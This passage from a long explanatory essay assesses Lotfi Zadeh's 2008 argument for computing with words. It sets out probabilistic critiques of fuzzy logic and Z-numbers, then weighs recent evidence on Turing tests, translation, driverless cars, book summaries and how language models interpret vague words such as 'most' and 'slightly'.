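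The "paradox" in Elkan's title was that a logic with such problems worked so well in machines. His encyclopedia entry attributes the success of fuzzy controllers to their smooth behaviour and readable rules, neither of which requires the degrees to be a correct theory of vague language. Elkan contrasted this success with research on using fuzzy logic to represent knowledge in AI, which he said had stayed almost entirely theoretical.

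In the paper on search engines, Zadeh conceded that reasoning under substantial imprecision has to proceed in short chains, because the conclusion of a long chain is likely to be empty or doubtful. A gearbox can choose a gear from speed and throttle in one step, but conversation and planning, the abilities he wanted to mechanize, often take many.

### Whether probability is enough

Some critics went further and held that probability already does everything fuzzy logic was meant to do. The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman argued this in "In Defense of Probability" (1985), and the statistician Dennis Lindley did so in 1987. Both treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what they know, rather than as a frequency over many trials. On this view, Robert's caller has no special problem and should use the sentence as evidence in forming a belief about when Robert gets home.

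Lindley supported the view with an argument about scoring. Suppose people express their uncertainty in numbers and are penalized according to how far each number is from what happens. Under fairly general conditions, anyone whose numbers do not satisfy the laws of probability, even after a change of scale, could have chosen other numbers that gave a lower penalty whatever happened.

That is a strong argument about uncertainty, but it does not obviously apply to vagueness. If Mary is known to be 25, no later event will reveal whether "Mary is young" was true, so there is nothing to score. Zadeh held that the two theories complement each other, because one deals with likelihood and the other with matters of degree. He compared possibility, probability and truth to the three primary colours, and existing theories of uncertainty to different mixtures of them.

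A Bayesian, who treats learning as the revision of probabilities, can reply that even when Mary's age is known, it is uncertain where the speaker draws the line for "young". On this reading, a degree of 0.8 for "young" at 25 means an 80% chance that the speaker's cut-off lies above 25. Polling experts, one of the methods Kreinovich described for finding membership functions, already produces a proportion that can be read this way. Zadeh allowed that one can define a word such as "small" precisely "as a fuzzy set or a probability distribution".

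Linguists have developed this into working models. In "Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation" (2017), Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman treated "tall" as meaning "taller than some threshold", where the listener does not know the threshold. The listener estimates the threshold and the person's height together, using what is known about heights in the group and how likely a speaker would be to choose the word. A very low threshold would make "tall" true of almost everyone and so hardly worth saying, while a very high one would make it true of almost no one. The resulting boundary is gradual and shifts with the group, so a tall jockey can be shorter than a tall basketball player. Zadeh's formula for the Swedes has no such mechanism, so someone has to draw a new curve for each group.

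The same approach works for Robert. If a listener thinks it equally likely that "about 6" means within 10, 15 or 20 minutes, keeps the 0.8 and assumes a normal distribution, the three answers are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.83, which average 0.90. The result no longer depends on one sharp window, but the listener has had to supply probabilities for the meanings as well as a distribution for the arrivals. Zadeh complained that people who calculate with probabilities often treat imprecise ones as exact, and the single figure of 0.90 does hide how much of it was assumed.

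A 2018 discussion of Zadeh's legacy in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine raised a different doubt about probability. The standard theory requires the probabilities of separate parts to add up to the probability of the whole, but imprecise events often cannot be divided cleanly into separate parts. "Young" and "middle-aged" overlap, for example. This is a problem for anyone who assigns probabilities directly to such words. It is less of a problem for Lassiter and Goodman, or for Zadeh's own calculation, because both assign probabilities to the exact quantities that the words describe.

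The Bayesian models considerably weaken the strong form of Zadeh's claim, because they compute with vague words using standard probability theory. Both approaches are workable, though, and a caller who knows nothing about how Robert's arrival times are distributed may reasonably prefer Zadeh's loose answer to an invented distribution.

### Reception of the 2008 article

Kalman, Kahan, Elkan, Cheeseman and Lindley all made their objections to fuzzy logic in general, at least twelve years before the 2008 article. Direct responses to the article are hard to find. Another reprint appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Intelligence* in November 2009, but mainstream AI researchers do not seem to have taken up the article's argument.

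An early citation appears in *Not only a lack of right definitions* (Diamant, 2010), a paper on machine intelligence by Emanuel Diamant, who had worked on computer vision. It lists the 2009 reprint among its references but never discusses it, and quotes Zadeh's 1999 paper instead. Diamant approved of Zadeh's attempt to get beyond number-crunching but thought that computing with words had dealt only with the fuzziness of individual words, and not with understanding or producing whole texts. This is a good criticism, and it applies to the Swedes and Robert problems, where Zadeh had to interpret the sentences himself. Diamant also argued that meaning is a convention among observers, so no machine can extract it from data, and that machine learning is a "delusion". Neural networks trained on text have since made that verdict hard to defend.

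Zadeh continued his own programme. Exaly's *lotfia zadeh publications by year* includes a 2009 paper on "extended fuzzy logic", a 2010 foreword to a journal section on computing with words, and "A Note on Z-numbers" from 2011. The Z-numbers paper became one of his better-known later works, and a 2018 tribute in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine named Z-numbers, fuzzy logic and soft computing among his main achievements.

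A Z-number is a pair (A, B), in which A is a vague restriction on a quantity and B is a description, also vague, of how reliable A is. The sentence about Robert's return can be written as the Z-number (about 6 pm, usually). The idea therefore gave a compact name to a pattern the earlier work had used for years. It also raised a new question, which was how to add or multiply such pairs.

The arithmetic is difficult because the reliabilities interact. Suppose Robert usually leaves the office at about 5:30 and the drive usually takes about half an hour. If each "usually" is a probability of 0.8, the probability that both statements are true is 0.64 if they are independent, but can be as low as 0.6 if they are not. When the reliabilities are vague, the calculation has to consider every pair of probability distributions that fits the two descriptions. The "about" in the sum also has to cover a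 wider range than in either part, so a few additions can produce a result too vague to be useful.

Researchers outside the fuzzy logic community were interested in the question in Zadeh's title but did not adopt his answer. In February 2009, the psychologist James McClelland, a pioneer of neural network models of the mind, published an article with a similar title, *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?* (McClelland, 2009). He agreed that people were still far better than machines at understanding language. But he listed "fluidity, adaptability, open-endedness, creativity, purposefulness, and insightfulness" as what computers lacked, and did not include a way to calculate with imprecise words.

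## The abilities machines lacked in 2008 and where they stand now

Zadeh illustrated his argument with tasks that machines could not do in 2008, and those are easier to check than his theory. In the abstract of the 2009 version, he wrote that automated customer service was "dumb", that translation software produced "nothing that can approach the quality of human translation", and that no machine could pass the Turing test or was likely to in the foreseeable future. In the February 2008 lecture, he also listed summarizing a book, driving in heavy city traffic and understanding natural language.

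Machines can now do most of these things. They are less consistent at understanding language, at least when the words are vague, and Zadeh's argument depended most on that ability.

### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which one is the person.

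In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 online workers. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As a check on the interrogators, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators chose as the human 23% of the time. In a further 396 games of 15 minutes each, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time.

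Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people it competed with. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit their idea of how people talk better than many people do.

These results depended on instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the character instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, so the researchers arguably supplied part of the performance. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role description to reduce their contribution. Their test was in Finnish and had no time limit, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that judges would catch the model, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from formal Finnish. But of 36 final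 verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a real person, and verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. With so small a sample, the judges' true accuracy could be about two-thirds, so the result supports the American one but isn't strong evidence on its own.

In an earlier test, described in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) also set no time limit, but only one participant mistook the older model GPT-4 for the human. Temtsin suggested that short time limits might explain other researchers' positive results. But the Finnish games were long, so GPT-4's age probably explains the difference better. Speech is still harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no speech-to-speech system passed a spoken version of the test.

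Machines have therefore passed the written test that Zadeh had in mind, although "the foreseeable future" is a vague phrase and he might fairly have said that 2026 lies beyond it. It is less clear what passing shows about intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness instead. In their games, interrogators made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was a person. The small talk is still relevant to Zadeh's argument, because conversing in loose everyday language was part of the first ability he listed.

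### Translation and the "electric brain"

As an example of AI's early exaggerations, Zadeh recalled a headline from the late 1940s: "Electric brain capable of translating foreign languages is being built." He was probably recalling *Electric Brain able to translate foreign languages is built* (Hill, 1949), which ran in the New York Times on 31 May 1949. Zadeh's "is being built" is more accurate than the original "is built", because the machine was still under construction in Los Angeles.

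The report was much more modest than its headline. The machine would store up to 60,000 English words with equivalents in as many as three languages, and look words up one at a time. Hill wrote that this would give "a crude word-for-word translation, lacking syntax", which the designers thought would still help scientists read foreign papers. The next day, a sceptical editorial in the same newspaper asked how a machine would decide whether the French word "pont" meant "bridge" or "deck", and predicted that machines would never produce great poetry or novels.

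Current systems translate whole passages and use the context to choose between "bridge" and "deck", so they are far more capable than the 1949 design. Whether they meet Zadeh's standard of human quality is harder to judge. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs the main regular comparison and ranks systems by human evaluation. The titles of its findings papers, listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), give a rough idea of the trend. The 2023 title described large language models as "here but not quite there yet", and the 2024 title stated that machine translation "is not solved yet". The 2025 title was "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets".

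Titles are weak evidence, but the last one suggests that ordinary texts no longer challenge the best systems enough. Automatic scores are not a good substitute for human judgment here. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality measure to choose among them. Zadeh's statement that nothing approaches human quality is no longer true, but it would be an overstatement to say that machines match good human translators on every kind of text and in every language.

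### Driving, summarizing and customer service

Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several American cities. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. The company's own staff did the study, and the cars operate only in areas that Waymo has mapped in advance. Even so, the cars drive themselves in heavy city traffic, a task Zadeh said in 2008 "we cannot automate".

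Zadeh wanted machines to drive by computing with descriptions of perceptions, but Waymo's engineers took the opposite approach and relied on measurements. Their cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to take far more measurements than any human driver could.

Machines can also summarize books, though they make mistakes. In "FABLES" (2024), Yekyung Kim and colleagues checked 3,158 claims in summaries of 26 recently published works of fiction, written by several language models. They hired people who had already read the books to do the checking. About 90% of the claims in summaries by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were faithful to the book. That model is several generations old, so current ones probably do better. A summary with one false claim in ten would mislead someone who hadn't read the book, but it is still a summary, and in 2008 Zadeh said that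 nobody could write a program to produce one.

Customer service is harder to assess because callers want their problem solved, not only a pleasant conversation. Jones and Bergen think that current systems could take over the brief exchanges in some jobs without anyone noticing. But a useful service system also has to turn a loosely worded request into the right action, and experiments on vague words suggest that systems can still get this wrong.

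### How models interpret vague words

In the most direct experiments, researchers ask a model what number a word stands for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models rate 11 expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and gave fairly similar numbers, although they rated most words a little higher.

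The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50. The models were more consistent than people. On a consistent scale, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

But a single number only crudely summarizes what people mean by such words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when it described a common event, or one with severe consequences. Context also affects models, but not always in the way it affects people. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models gave an expression a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true,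 and that people did this much less.

When a model uses such words about its own answers, they are only a partial guide to whether the answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people gave to 115 expressions and used them to turn the words of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance.

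People and models differ more in how they use words for quantities. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed pictures of 100 squares and circles to 240 people and five models in six languages. Each person and model completed a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and estimated the proportion of squares. The estimates distinguished miscounting from an unusual use of the word.

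People most often used "most" when they thought that 91 to 100% of the objects were squares, partly because they couldn't choose "all" or "almost all". The two reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering, had the same choices but used "most" most often between 51 and 70%. In one comparison, the middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40 to 80%, while the models' ran only from 30 to 50%. The reasoning models seem to have switched from "many" to "most" at about one half, the boundary in the textbook definition of "most". If so, they were using the word more like logicians than like ordinary speakers, the kind of mismatch Zadeh complained about.

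The three models without this reasoning training did worse in other ways. GPT-4o, for example, often used "most" for proportions below one half. All five models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer systems.

Vague words cause more practical trouble when a model has to act on them. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and had it set the percentage. Tabach repeated the request with nine other words, up to "drastically". The model set 50% for each of the four weakest words, including "slightly" and "somewhat", but only 45% for the stronger "moderately".

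The starting point affected the model's choice even more than the word did. When the request said that innovation already took up 75% of the time, the model chose 80% for all ten words, including "drastically". When it started at 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Some of this is sensible, because there is little room for a drastic increase above 75%, but a user who writes "slightly" and gets half of everybody's working time assigned to innovation has good reason to complain. Tabach did not test people on the same requests, so it is unclear how far the model's choices differ from a human assistant's.

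*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a philosophical objection that goes further than any of these experiments. It gives the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. He is tall for his age but short for a human being, so the meaning of "Malik is quite tall" depends on which comparison the speaker intends. By this argument, a language model has no such intentions, so its use of "tall" has no definite meaning unless the user's question supplies one. In practice the question often does, for example when a parent asks about a child's growth. The objection would apply equally to Zadeh's method, in which a person has to choose the curve for "tall" before the computation starts.

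### Two readings of the success of neural networks

Language models are neural networks that engineers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. At each step the network produces an ordinary probability distribution over the possible continuations, and a numerical optimization method adjusts billions of numbers in the network to make the correct one more probable. Later training rewards useful answers. At no step do engineers write down what words mean or translate sentences into Zadeh's constraints.

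The simplest reading is that his central claim, that AI's existing tools could not provide these abilities, was wrong. Engineers have since built machines with many of them using standard probability and a lot of computing power. The remaining problems with "most" and "slightly" don't show that he was right. In the experiment by Montero and colleagues, the reasoning models put the quantity words in a more human order than the other models did, and they differed from those models in having additional training, not fuzzy logic.

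A defender of Zadeh can reply that neural networks do not work with true and false either, since their internal values vary by degrees. Zadeh counted them as part of soft computing, so he was clearly not hostile to the methods that succeeded. His forecast that soft computing would grow in importance was a good one.

But nobody calls a weather model fuzzy logic just because its values vary by degrees. The numbers inside a language model do not have the fixed meaning that degrees of membership have. Zadeh also asked specifically for computing with words and precisiation, not for soft computing in general.

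A better argument in Zadeh's defense comes from his phrase "computing with words". A chatbot takes in and produces ordinary sentences, so it fits his definition very well. In that sense he was right that machines would need to work with words, at a time when most computing was about numbers. But he wrongly expected them to give each sentence an exact mathematical meaning first, a step that the neural networks behind chatbots skip.

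McClelland came closer to the mechanism six months after Zadeh's article. He expected an architecture that was "fundamentally sub-symbolic throughout", meaning that it would not operate on explicit symbols and rules, and that rule-like thinking would emerge from simpler processes. He also discussed training a system directly for good prediction while its internal model stayed "inchoate", which is almost the reverse of precisiation. He was less sure that this approach would be enough, and thought a system might also need something like human upbringing and education.

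Learning is the largest omission from Zadeh's diagnosis. Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Passed the Turing Test* that Turing thought a machine should prepare for the test by learning from experience. Turing regarded building in the intended result as "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a person inside the machine. Zadeh's worked examples come close to this because a person does the interpreting.

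Something like precisiation may still have a smaller role alongside a language model. After finding that human-assigned values fitted the models' words imperfectly, Duan and colleagues used the models' record of right and wrong answers to learn a separate number for each expression. Expressions with similar meanings got similar numbers unless the data suggested otherwise. With the resulting table, they could judge the reliability of an answer from that answer alone, about as well as methods that require the model to answer the same question several times.

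Like Zadeh's dictionary, the table gives vague words an explicit numerical meaning. However, it gives each expression one number instead of a fuzzy set, and the numbers come from ordinary statistical fitting. The table also works only because the model has already processed the rest of the sentence. A company could similarly specify how large a change "slightly" should mean in the instructions from Tabach's experiment. That would be close to what Honda's engineers did with "low speed", and useful for the same reason.
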